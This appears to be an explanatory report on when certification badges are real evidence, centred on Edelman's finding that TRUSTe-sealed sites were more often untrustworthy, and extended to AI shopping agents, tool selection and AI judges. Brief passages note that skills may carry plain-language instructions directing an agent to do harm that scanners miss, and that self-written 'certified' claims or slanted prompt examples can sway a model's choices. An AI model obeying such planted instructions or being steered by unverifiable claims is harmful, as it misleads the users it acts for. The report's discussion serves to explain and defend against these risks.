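# When certification badges mislead people and AI evaluators

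## What a badge claims and when it is evidence

A certification badge is a mark used to claim that an outside body has checked a website, product or company. People reasonably expect to be safer when they see one, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that websites with the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known website certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it.

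A badge (or seal) should be backed by a certificate, which is a third party's statement that a named subject met a stated standard at a stated time. Whether the badge is good evidence depends on how the third party came to make that statement and on which subjects sought certification.

### The parties and the life of a certificate

The body that writes a standard often does not check whether anyone meets it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many of the standards that companies mention beside their badges, but it issues no certificates and lets no one use its logo in connection with certification, so the phrase "ISO certified" is strictly speaking wrong. A certifier examines the applicant, which may be a company, website, product, model or tool, and grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditation body may in turn attest that the certifier works according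 to international standards. Accreditation is optional. ISO advises companies to look for it but adds that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Readers usually see only the badge, not the standard, the certifier's examination or any accreditation.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a convenient example. The standard covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and controls it uses to govern its work on or with AI. Certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management-system certificates of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces clauses of both. Assessors at NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, use this form to review a certifier's procedures.

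When a company applies for certification, it tells the certifier which sites and activities the certificate should cover, which processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped prepare the system. The company proposes the certificate's coverage, called its scope, and the certifier must make sure that it includes all the significant processes and risks. The certifier may not run the company's internal audits or sell it advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. If the company wants to keep source code or raw data confidential, the certifier decides whether it can audit properly without them. If it cannot, the audit has to wait.

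The first audit has two stages, and the people who carry it out are not allowed to decide whether to grant the certificate. Before granting it, the certifier must verify that the applicant has corrected every major failure to meet the standard. For minor failures, the certifier only has to accept a plan to correct them, so a newly certified applicant may still have known faults.

The document lists the company, the standard and its version, the scope, the certifier, the relevant dates and an identification code. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also include a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The company may therefore advertise on its website that its management system is certified, but it may not put the mark on a product or lead customers to think the certifier examined its chatbot.

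After that, the certifier conducts an on-site surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a full recertification audit in the third year. The surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. Some certifiers had been printing a one-year expiry date on certificates, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit and partly to limit misuse of a three-year document. European Accreditation (2026) ruled in *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* that certificates must show the end of the three-year cycle.

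A certificate can also end early. The certifier must suspend it if, for example, the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit, and the certification is invalid during the suspension. If the client does not fix the problem in the time allowed (suspensions mostly last no longer than six months), the certifier narrows the certificate's scope or withdraws (revokes) it. After a withdrawal, the client must stop advertising the certificate. Anyone may ask the certifier about a certificate's current status, and for accredited certificates ISO also points to IAF CertSearch, a searchable database. But the badge image stays on a web page until somebody removes it, so a reader who looks only at the page cannot tell whether the certificate is still valid.

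### Five marks that look alike

Many marks that resemble certification badges are not issued by a certifier, and the most familiar of these is the "CE" that manufacturers put on goods sold in Europe as a self-declaration. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, no central EU body grants the mark. The manufacturer affixes it to declare that the product met EU requirements when it went on the market. For some products, typically riskier ones such as medical devices, the law requires an assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, whose four-digit number must then appear beside the letters. The letters alone can establish that a manufacturer has made a legal claim and must be able to show the authorities its documentation, and the number can also establish that an outside organisation took part.

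A third-party certificate adds a check by someone other than the interested party. It can establish that the named subject met the named standard, within the certificate's scope, when the certifier checked, but not that the standard covers what the reader is worried about.

Marketplaces also award their own labels, which are not third-party certificates. According to SlashGear's *Can You Rely On Amazon's 'Overall Pick' When Shopping Online?*, an algorithm gives Amazon's "Overall Pick" label to products with high ratings, good prices and quick shipping. If the reviews are genuine, such a label can show that a product has sold and that buyers liked it. But some shoppers think Amazon has also checked the products it labels. *Amazon 'betraying trust' of millions of consumers with flawed Amazon's Choice endorsement* (Simmonds, 2020) reports a British survey by the consumer organisation Which?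 on a similar label, "Amazon's Choice". Of the 896 respondents who had recently seen the logo, 44% believed that Amazon had checked the product's quality and 35% that it had checked its safety. Which? also found the label on a security camera that had failed the organisation's security tests and that it had already reported to Amazon. Amazon replied that it weighs factors meant to keep out unsafe products and fake reviews, and it removed the label from some products.

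ClawHub, a marketplace run by the AI agent software maker OpenClaw, puts automated scan labels on "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. When somebody publishes a skill, ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of the files and looks it up at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If VirusTotal has no existing analysis, its language model reads the package and summarises what the code does. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones, and it repeats the scan daily. A benign label can establish that one scanner recognised nothing bad on a given day. OpenClaw itself warns that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", because an ordinary-language instruction that tells an agent to do something harmful may match no known virus.

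The cryptographic signature, the last of the five, is the most reliable and makes the narrowest claim. On npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software, a green check mark beside a package's version number means that the package has signed "provenance". npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that clicking the mark leads to the package's source code and build instructions, and to a public log entry showing that an authorised user published it. Anyone can verify the signatures with a single command. npm's *Generating provenance statements* says explicitly that provenance does not rule out malicious code. Harness, a software vendor, describes a 2026 case in which attackers used legitimate build systems to release malicious packages with valid and accurate provenance.

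### Automated evaluators

The reader of a badge may be an automated evaluator, which is software that chooses, scores or screens on someone's behalf. In this report, that software is usually a language model.

Shopping agents are the most visible kind of AI evaluator. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa told 22 AI agents to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a purchase that matched the shopper's needs or in a suitable suggestion. In November 2026, OpenAI nevertheless introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. In such a purchase, the agent may be the only one that looks at the badge.

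Other agents choose tools, such as a service that sends email or searches a database. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to outside software. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the application gives the model each tool's name, description and input format, and the model picks a tool using only this text and the user's request. In many registries, each provider writes its own description (Wang, 2026, *Advertising to Agents*). If such a description includes the word "certified", the provider put it there, and the model has nothing to check it against when it chooses.

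An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers or systems. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, 2026) studied one that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The experiment held the answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples in the judge's prompt. When the examples leaned towards "yes", the acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one set of questions and 20 on another. A claimed endorsement might also affect the verdict, since it too is text that the judge reads alongside the answer.

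### When a badge should raise trust

Suppose that a subject is either good or bad in whatever respect the reader cares about. Before seeing the badge, the reader thinks it good with probability P(good). Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

P(good | badge) = P(badge | good) × P(good) / [P(badge | good) × P(good) + P(badge | bad) × P(bad)]

The badge is good news if this exceeds P(good). Dividing both sides by P(good) and multiplying out leaves the condition

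P(badge | good) > P(badge | good) × P(good) + P(badge | bad) × P(bad)

The right-hand side is the average rate at which subjects carry the badge. Good subjects can exceed that average only if they carry the badge more often than bad ones do, so the condition reduces to P(badge | good) > P(badge | bad). Edelman derives the same inequality and notes that it holds exactly when the share of good subjects is higher among those with the badge than among those without it, which is easier to test.

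Seeing a badge multiplies the odds that its subject is good, P(good) / P(bad), by the likelihood ratio, P(badge | good) / P(badge | bad). A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so the reader can ignore the badge.

The ratio depends on what "good" means. The green check mark on an npm package has a very high ratio if "good" means that the package came from the source code it links to. If "good" means harmless, the ratio may be close to 1, since an attacker who has taken over the build system gets the same check mark as everyone else.

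To carry a genuine badge a subject must do two things: apply, and pass. (Forged badges skip both.) The likelihood ratio therefore splits into two factors:

[P(apply | good) / P(apply | bad)] × [P(pass | good applicant) / P(pass | bad applicant)]

The certifier's test enters only into the second. An invented example shows how much the first can matter. Let 90% of subjects be good. Half of the good ones apply for the badge and 80% of the bad ones do; the certifier passes 90% of the good applicants and 60% of the bad. Among 1,000 subjects that gives:

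| | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Applicants | 450 | 80 | 84.9% |
| With the badge | 405 | 48 | 89.4% |
| Without the badge | 495 | 52 | 90.5% |

The first factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the second is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Their product is 0.94, so a reader who sees the badge should lower the probability that the subject is good from 90% to 89.4%. The certifier in this example is honest and its test is informative. If good and bad subjects had applied at the same rate, the badge would have raised the probability to 93.1%. But the applicants were worse than the population as a whole, and the test made up for most, but not all, of that difference.

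Economists call the problem in the first factor adverse selection, which means that worse participants are more likely to take up an offer, in this case a certificate. The idea comes from markets where one side knows something the other cannot see. Edelman cites George Akerlof's work on "lemons", bad used cars whose defects the seller knows and the buyer does not, and the worry that bad drivers want more insurance than good ones. Adverse selection does not appear everywhere it could in theory. A French study of novice drivers, who have had little chance to learn how well they drive, found no link between the insurance they bought and the claims they made.

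ClawHub scans every published skill, so authors do not choose whether to apply. The first factor is therefore 1, and the label is as informative as the scanner. The reader of a voluntary certificate has to estimate both factors, because applicants select themselves. Later sections cover each factor, starting with who applied for the TRUSTe seal.

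## The TRUSTe study: certified sites that were less trustworthy

It is hard to find out whether untrustworthy sites were more eager than others to have the TRUSTe seal, because a site's bad behaviour often starts only after a visitor has entered an email address or installed a program. TRUSTe also relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. To get around this problem, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically for spam, spyware and other hazards. He posted his study in September 2006 and published a revised version as a conference paper in 2009. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (2011), has the same main result.

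### How SiteAdvisor tested the sites

SiteAdvisor used robots, programs that visit web pages automatically. One robot filled in every web form it found with a unique email address each time, so SiteAdvisor could trace any later mail to that form and count how much junk each site generated. Another robot downloaded every program a site offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer so that one program could not contaminate the next test, and scanned for spyware. Other systems looked for excessive pop-ups, security exploits, scams and links to other bad sites.

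Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor's data marked it so. A large American internet provider, which he agreed not to name, gave him a list of about half a million of the most visited sites. He matched this list against the member lists that the certifiers TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published on their websites. BBBOnLine was the online arm of the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American self-regulation body with local chapters. For earlier years, he used the Internet Archive's copies of TRUSTe's list.

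### The counts

| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The likelihood ratio follows from the rows of the table:

P(seal | trustworthy) = 874 / 516,183 = 0.169%

P(seal | untrustworthy) = 50 / 13,198 = 0.379%

Likelihood ratio = 0.169 / 0.379 ≈ 0.45

A visitor to one of these popular sites should have put the odds that it was trustworthy at about 39 to 1 before looking for a seal, and at about 17 to 1 after seeing the TRUSTe seal. The estimated ratio of the second odds to the first is imprecise because it rests on only 50 untrustworthy members, but its 95% confidence interval, about 0.34 to 0.59, is well below 1.

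Still, 94.6% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the other sites. Anyone who had used the seal as a warning sign would have rejected 874 trustworthy sites to avoid 50 untrustworthy ones.

The counts don't show how much of the difference came from who applied and how much from who passed, because SiteAdvisor had no list of rejected applicants. But unless TRUSTe's review favoured untrustworthy applicants, trustworthy ones were at least as likely to pass. The factor for passing would then be at least 1 and the factor for applying at most 0.45, which would mean that untrustworthy sites were at least 2.2 times as likely to apply as trustworthy ones.

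Some TRUSTe members were hard to defend. MaxMoolah offered "free" gifts to people who completed a long series of partner offers, and one test address given to the site received 485 emails a week from many senders. Direct Revenue made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent, disguised itself as a printer driver and reinstalled itself when users removed it. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* also describes a member that sent more than 320 emails a week, and another whose "free" credit report cost $12.95 a month unless the customer remembered to cancel.

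### Popularity and complexity

A gap between two groups of sites may come from something other than the seal. Edelman therefore estimated a probit model, in which the probability that a site is trustworthy is

Φ(a + b × certified + other characteristics)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and "certified" is 1 for a site with the seal and 0 for any other. With no other characteristics in the model, a is 1.96 and b is −0.356. Φ(1.96) is 97.5% and Φ(1.96 − 0.356) is 94.6%, which are just the shares in the table.

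Adding each site's traffic rank changed b to −0.302. Busier sites were slightly less trustworthy, so traffic accounted for a little of the gap. Edelman had included traffic in case popular sites were both safer and more likely to be certified, which would have made the seal look more reliable than it was. Also adding a crude measure of site type (.com, .org or another ending) changed b to −0.276. The p-value was below 0.001 in all these models.

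A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, and a site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in ways that a page of plain text cannot. Edelman repeated the analysis on only those sites that had email forms, downloads or both. The coefficient was still negative, at −0.187, but it was about half as large as in the first model and significant only at the 5% level. With the new model's constant of 1.67, it implies that roughly 6.9% of complex sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 4.7% of those without it. By this estimate, sites with the seal were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy, compared with more than twice as likely in the raw counts.

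The smaller figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to fill in a form, because they can already see that the site has one. Even by that figure, the seal is a bad sign. But the study has few controls, and some of the remaining difference could come from types of business that both send a lot of mail and like seals, such as free-gift sites. That doesn't matter to a visitor who can't tell such businesses apart, because the seal predicts trouble whatever the reason.

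### A membership that got worse

Edelman also looked up how SiteAdvisor rated the sites on TRUSTe's old member lists. The table gives one list for each year.

| Date of list | Members | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 1999 | 319 | 2.19% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.77% |
| January 2001 | 1,550 | 2.26% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.61% |
| January 2003 | 1,208 | 2.24% |
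| April 2004 | 1,225 | 2.29% |
| February 2005 | 1,263 | 2.93% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.41% |

The 3.41% and the 5.4% above cover different sets of sites. This series covers TRUSTe's whole member list, 1,554 sites in January 2006, while the 5.4% covers only the 924 members that were also on the internet provider's list of popular sites. The 3.41% is also not comparable to the 2.5% for uncertified sites, which were all popular ones.

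SiteAdvisor did not exist in 1998, so Edelman used each site's current rating as a proxy for its past behaviour, which assumes that a site's trustworthiness doesn't change. A member that sent spam in 1999 and later stopped would count as trustworthy in every year. The data therefore show that TRUSTe's later membership lists had a larger share of sites rated untrustworthy in 2006, but not how many members were misbehaving in any earlier year. The 1998 figure of zero is also weak evidence, because a list of 28 sites would often include no untrustworthy ones by chance. The rise from 1.77% in 2000 to 3.41% in 2006 is stronger evidence, since both lists had about 1,500 members.

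### BBBOnLine

BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better. Among the popular sites, 3 of its 287 members (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, so on these figures the BBB seal was evidence that a site was trustworthy.

Edelman reports that industry sources credited BBB's closer examination of applicants. Applicants had to belong to a local BBB chapter, which had its own requirements, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The certifier then applied about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices.

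Only three of the 287 BBB members were untrustworthy, however, which is a small number to draw conclusions from. If BBB members were untrustworthy at the same rate as other sites, we would expect about seven, and there would be about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer. The probit coefficient is positive in all three models that cover the full list of sites (0.349, 0.395 and 0.416, each with a standard error of 0.217), but it is not statistically significant in any of them.

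Among complex sites, the published coefficient for BBB is negative (−0.439, with a standard error of 0.236) in both Edelman's October 2006 draft and the 2009 paper, although the text of the 2009 paper says that BBB's positive result holds for complex sites too. The minus sign is probably a misprint. If the coefficient were negative, a standard error of that size would imply about five untrustworthy complex BBB sites, but BBB had only three untrustworthy members in total. A positive coefficient with the same standard error would imply about three. The coefficient is not significant with either sign. The abstract of the 2011 article, unlike that of the 2009 paper, does not mention BBBOnLine.

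BBB's stricter review was also slow. BBB had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman checked. Its separate Reliability seal had tens of thousands of members, which received less scrutiny and were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. Connolly (2008) records in *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* that the privacy programme stopped taking applications in 2007 and closed on 1 July 2008.

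### Endorsement by search engines

In both the draft and the journal article, Edelman also treats a search engine's choice of what to display as a kind of endorsement. In January 2006 he collected ordinary results and advertisements for 1,397 popular search terms from five search engines. On all five, the advertised sites were more often untrustworthy than the ordinary results. Among Google's top ten ordinary results, 2.7% of sites were untrustworthy, compared with 5.9% among its top ten advertisements. On Ask, the shares were 2.9% and 8.3%.

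The comparison supports Edelman's explanation of the TRUSTe result. Advertisers choose to apply and pay for their places, much as sites do for a seal. Ordinary search results depend heavily on links from other websites, and people are less willing to link to a bad site.

### TRUSTe's reply

On its blog on 25 September 2006, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion that its members were less trustworthy than other sites. Its best argument is that SiteAdvisor measured something other than what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe required a site to disclose what personal data it collected and how it used the data, to offer certain choices, and to take part in a complaints procedure called Watchdog. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not "an authority on privacy".

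This is correct about the seal's rules, and Edelman had conceded as much. He wrote in his comparison of the programmes that TRUSTe's web seal did not restrict bundled adware, email volume or links to bad sites. MaxMoolah's privacy policy allowed it to pass on users' email addresses, so its 485 emails a week need not have broken any TRUSTe rule. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to spam and spyware, which Edelman argues are what people worry about when they look for a seal. It does not show that 50 members violated their certificates.

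TRUSTe had encouraged people to treat its seal as a sign of general trustworthiness. In its 2007 member list, *Who's on the List?*, it wrote that the list "includes the most trustworthy online businesses". Even for privacy alone, its standards were not especially high. Connolly found that they did not require organisations to limit the data they collect or to keep it accurate and relevant, which are two principles of the OECD's privacy guidelines, an international standard. TRUSTe nevertheless described the programme on its website as consistent with those guidelines.

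TRUSTe added that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe erred toward trusting them. An overly strict test would raise the failure rate among sites with and without the seal, so strictness alone could not produce the gap. The test would have to be stricter on the kind of site that TRUSTe certified. Edelman's analysis of complex sites addresses the most obvious way this could happen, and the gap was smaller but still present.

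Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company, and disclosed this in the draft, the conference paper and his post. A study that made seals look unreliable would have made SiteAdvisor look more useful. However, the automated tests left him little room to favour particular sites, and he matched the results to the certifiers' own lists. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to question his definition of "trustworthy" than to question his counts.

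TRUSTe also called its review rigorous because, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification. That figure means little without knowing which sites failed. At that rate, 126 sites would have failed for every 924 that passed. On the assumption most favorable to TRUSTe, all 126 were untrustworthy. Adding the 50 untrustworthy sites that passed gives 176 of 1,050 applicants, or 17%, almost seven times the share among popular sites as a whole. If the rejected sites were instead no worse than the rest, the review did not lower the share of untrustworthy sites. On either assumption, untrustworthy sites applied too often for the review to compensate.

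TRUSTe said every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. Edelman had already noted in his draft that TRUSTe did not publish these changes even in general terms, so outsiders could not tell whether a typical change meant collecting less data or rewording a paragraph. SiteAdvisor tested the sites after the changes were made, so the 5.4% figure already reflects any improvements.

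TRUSTe corrected Edelman on one of the four companies he had singled out. FunWebProducts, which installed a browser toolbar along with free screensavers and smileys, had never been certified, but a database error had put it on TRUSTe's customer list. The error invalidates that example and raises doubt about Edelman's counts, because he took his data from the same list. Edelman replied that the list had also included six near-identical sites from the same owner and that some of the entries had been there for at least 17 months. If all seven were among his 50 untrustworthy members, removing them leaves 43 out of 917, or 4.7%, which is still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

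Two of the other companies, Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah, had left the programme by the time TRUSTe replied. Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe in a comment below the reply, said some companies had gone because Edelman pointed them out. By then, Direct Revenue had been listed for at least eight months and MaxMoolah for more than thirteen. The fourth company, Webhancer, made tracking software that Edelman had repeatedly seen install itself without consent. Webhancer kept its seal, but TRUSTe said the company would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

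As proof that it enforced its rules, TRUSTe said it had publicly terminated Gratis Internet, which sold the personal data of 7.2 million people despite promising not to, and that New York's attorney general had sued the company afterwards. But Connolly writes that the state's investigation and lawsuit began well before TRUSTe acted. TRUSTe had also investigated Gratis in 2004 and found no violation of the company's privacy policy. From January 2003 until Edelman wrote his draft, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

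### Two earlier studies of privacy seals

Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon had reached a similar result a few years earlier by reading privacy policies. According to Edelman, they scored 200 sites by hand and found that sites with a seal had policies that allowed more invasive data collection than sites without one. Caslon Analytics' *Privacy guide* quotes them as calling it "perhaps ironic" that sites advertising their concern for privacy were more likely to intrude on it. Their result supports Edelman's with a measure specifically about privacy, which weakens TRUSTe's main objection. However, a policy covers only what a site discloses, so a site could score well by leaving things out.

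Sunder, Jamal and Maier (2002), in *Privacy in E-Commerce*, were more favourable to the certifiers. They studied 100 high-traffic American shopping and service sites and found that, with a few exceptions, the sites' practices matched their stated policies reasonably well. They saw little evidence that competition among certifiers was lowering standards.

*Enforced Standards Versus Evolution by General Acceptance* (Jamal, Maier and Sunder, 2003), a follow-up by the same researchers, restates their figures and compares American with British sites. Thirty-four of the American sites had paid for a seal, nearly all from TRUSTe. The researchers used a program to check whether each site let outside companies place cookies, small files that can track a visitor, and then looked for any mention of this in its privacy policy.

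| | 34 sites with a seal | 66 sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| Let outside companies place cookies | 31 (91%) | 48 (73%) |
| Did so without disclosing it | 1 (3%) | 18 (27%) |

Visitors who wanted to avoid outside tracking altogether would have done better on the sites without a seal, while those who minded only undisclosed tracking would have done much better on the sites with one. TRUSTe's rules required disclosure, so the seal was informative about what it certified. The figures also support the doubt about LaRose and Rifon's method, since the policies of sites without a seal more often failed to mention the tracking.

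Jamal and colleagues also tested email, much as SiteAdvisor did later, by registering at each site under a separate identity. When they asked a site not to share their details, they received an average of 0.45 messages a week. One site sent 48% of these messages, and five sites sent 92%.

A sample of 34 sites with seals is too small to check Edelman's result, because at the rate he found, it would contain only about two untrustworthy sites. Edelman also objects that the 34 were well-known sites certified by 2001, and his data over time suggest that TRUSTe's membership got worse after that.

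## Why weak applicants seek badges and readers keep trusting them

Owners of untrustworthy websites, much like honest owners, bought the TRUSTe seal because it was likely to bring in more money than it cost. The first factor of the likelihood ratio, which compares how often good and bad subjects apply, depends on how the badge's expected revenue compares with its cost for each group.

### Lemons and costly signals

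George Akerlof's article *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows why an honest seller would want a badge. In its main example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owners can see x. At any price p up to 2, owners sell only cars worth less than p to them, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2 and is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, who won't pay p for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them, until nobody sells anything.

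A seller with a good car would therefore pay for a way to prove it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out what such a proof requires. In his example, some workers produce 2 and others 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y, and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't raise output, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Meeting the requirement therefore raises anyone's wage by 1, but costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. If y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by meeting it, so the requirement sorts the workers perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and employers could not use it to tell them apart.

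A certifier's fee doesn't separate good applicants from bad ones, because both pay the same amount. To do that, a badge needs requirements that bad applicants find harder to meet, and TRUSTe had few of these. Edelman points out that the first rule on its list, that members must let people unsubscribe from emails, was already American law, and that the card networks already demanded the encryption TRUSTe required for card numbers. In its early days the programme reportedly required only that a site have a privacy policy, which a dishonest owner can write as easily as an honest one.

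### When applying pays

In Spence's example, both groups of workers gain equally from being seen as productive. But a dishonest website may gain more from a badge than an honest one, because deceiving a customer can be more profitable than satisfying one.

Suppose that a badge brings a site n extra customers a year, each worth m in profit. Applying costs A, mostly in staff time, whether or not the certifier accepts the site. If the certifier does accept it, which happens with probability p, the site also pays an annual fee, F. (Edelman notes that certifiers earned a fee for granting a certificate and nothing for refusing one.) Applying is worthwhile if

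p × (n × m − F) > A

Dividing by p and moving F to the other side gives

n × m > F + A / p

The left-hand side is the badge's value to the site, and the right-hand side is the minimum value that makes applying worthwhile. The risk of refusal raises this minimum only through A / p. If applying were free, even a site with a 1% chance of passing should apply.

Let F be $5,000. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, and Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, put the usual cost of a web seal at between $2,500 and $75,000 a year. Let the badge bring a little-known site 1,000 extra customers. An honest site makes $10 from each, so the badge is worth $10,000 to it. A deceptive site makes $30 from each, perhaps by selling their addresses or enrolling them in a subscription they overlooked, so the badge is worth $30,000. These invented figures produce the following hurdles:

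| Applicant | Chance of passing | Hurdle if applying costs $1,000 | Hurdle if applying costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest site | 95% | $6,053 | $8,158 |
| Deceptive site, lax test | 80% | $6,250 | $8,750 |
| Deceptive site, strict test | 10% | $15,000 | $35,000 |

The lax test is almost equally hard for both sites, and both apply, but the deceptive one has much more to gain. If applying costs $1,000, the deceptive site would apply even for a badge that brought only 209 extra customers, while the honest site would need 606.

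A strict test alone doesn't stop the deceptive site from applying. It raises the hurdle to $15,000, but the badge is worth twice that to the site, so the site applies and the certifier usually refuses it. The site stays away only if the test is strict and applying costs $3,000. The higher cost matters much less to honest applicants because they are seldom refused.

Customers may already know and trust some honest sites. The badge might bring such a site only 300 extra customers, worth $3,000, which is less than the fee. If half of the honest sites are in this position and all of the deceptive ones are little known, the first factor is 0.5. The lax test multiplies this by 0.95 / 0.8, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.59, so the badge is evidence that a site is deceptive. The strict test multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.1, giving 4.75, even though every deceptive site still applies.

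The model leaves out the risk of losing the badge later, which should deter deceptive sites more than honest ones. This risk was slight at TRUSTe. Edelman cites the company's own fact sheet, which reports a total of two revocations in ten years.

The assumption that little-known sites gain most has good support. Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, analysed randomised experiments covering more than 250,000 transactions at 493 online retailers. Seals helped small retailers more than large ones, and had more effect on new shoppers than on experienced ones. Most small retailers are presumably honest, so this doesn't show that seals help cheats in particular. But a site that cheats its customers will struggle to become well known for good service, so it is likely to be among those that gain most from a seal.

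### Good firms that skip the badge

The well-known site in the example goes without the badge only because it isn't worth the fee. In *Too Cool for School?* (2002), Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To argue that going without can itself be a signal, which they call countersignalling.

Their model has senders of low, medium and high quality, and receivers who also get some imperfect information about each sender, such as a reference or word of mouth. Medium senders use the signal because receivers might otherwise take them for low ones. High senders can count on the other information to prevent that mistake, and the signal would make them look like medium senders, so they leave it out, even when it would take little to send. The researchers tested the idea in a laboratory game and found that participants could learn to countersignal.

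If firms treated a certification badge this way, those in the middle of the market would have one, while the best and the worst would go without. A badge could then raise a reader's opinion of an unknown company but lower it for a company with an excellent reputation. Someone who knew nothing else about a company without a badge could not tell whether it was among the best or the worst.

Some well-known companies displayed TRUSTe's seal, so it is not a good example of countersignalling. Microsoft put the seal beside the title of its online privacy policy, and eBay put it on its registration page. Edelman suggests a political reason for such memberships. The companies that founded TRUSTe wanted private certification as an alternative to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. They needed to convince regulators, whatever their customers already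 thought of them. Their membership also gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could later use.

### Why readers do not learn

People should eventually learn to ignore a badge that is worthless or worse. Sites would then have no reason to pay for it, and the certifier would go out of business. But TRUSTe stayed in business, and Edelman offers two possible explanations.

One reason users keep trusting a badge is that some of them learn slowly and judge it by the sites that carried it in the past. Suppose a certifier starts with 100 members, one of them bad, and adds another 100 the next year, ten of them bad. The share of bad members is now 5.5%, but users who go by the previous year's members still believe it is 1%. If 2.5% of uncertified sites are bad, the later members benefit from the early members' reputation, because these users think certified sites are less likely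 to be bad than uncertified ones when they are now more likely to be.

Edelman's other explanation is that some users are naive and trust the badge no matter how its holders behave. Certification then stays profitable as long as there are enough of these users to cover its cost.

Slow learning predicts that a certifier's membership will start out good and get worse. TRUSTe's did get worse, but not steadily. The share of its certified sites later rated untrustworthy was about the same in April 2004 as in January 1999, and almost all of the rise came over the next 21 months. The rise could also have other causes. If newer websites were generally less trustworthy than older ones, any certifier that kept adding members would show the same trend, and Edelman has no matching series for uncertified sites.

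Slow learners eventually learn too, so they cannot sustain a bad badge indefinitely. In 2024, some 18 years after Edelman first published his result, Lins and colleagues still cited TRUSTe's privacy seal as an example of an internationally recognised seal. A badge that lasts this long after such criticism must have improved, have users who never learn, or have a steady supply of new users who haven't learnt yet.

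Readers also find it hard to learn from experience whether to trust a seal. SiteAdvisor's robots could trace spam to its source, but someone who uses one email address everywhere may get hundreds of unwanted messages without knowing which site is responsible or whether that site had a seal.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Readers who learn slowly would benefit from faster information, and Edelman suggests that regulators could publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. This would do little for people who never look beyond the badge. Protecting them requires making the badge more reliable, for example by holding certifiers liable for negligent certifications, which Edelman also proposes.

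### What seals do to shoppers

A seller can find out what a seal is worth by showing it to only some visitors. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat et al., 2013) uses data from a randomised experiment of this kind that a large seal provider ran at one online retailer. In 9,098 shopping sessions, shoppers were more likely to buy when the seal was present. Because all the sessions were at the same shop, the difference cannot come from better shops having more seals.

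Two retailers tested how a seal from a company called buySAFE affected sales. Visitors who saw the seal were 7.6% more likely to buy at OrientalFurniture.com and 10.1% more likely at HelmetCity.com, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360. These figures are probably on the high side, because a retailer whose test failed would have had less reason to tell the press. The seal also came with 30-day guarantees, including up to $500 for undelivered purchases and up to $10,000 for identity theft, so some of the extra buyers may have been responding sensibly to free insurance.

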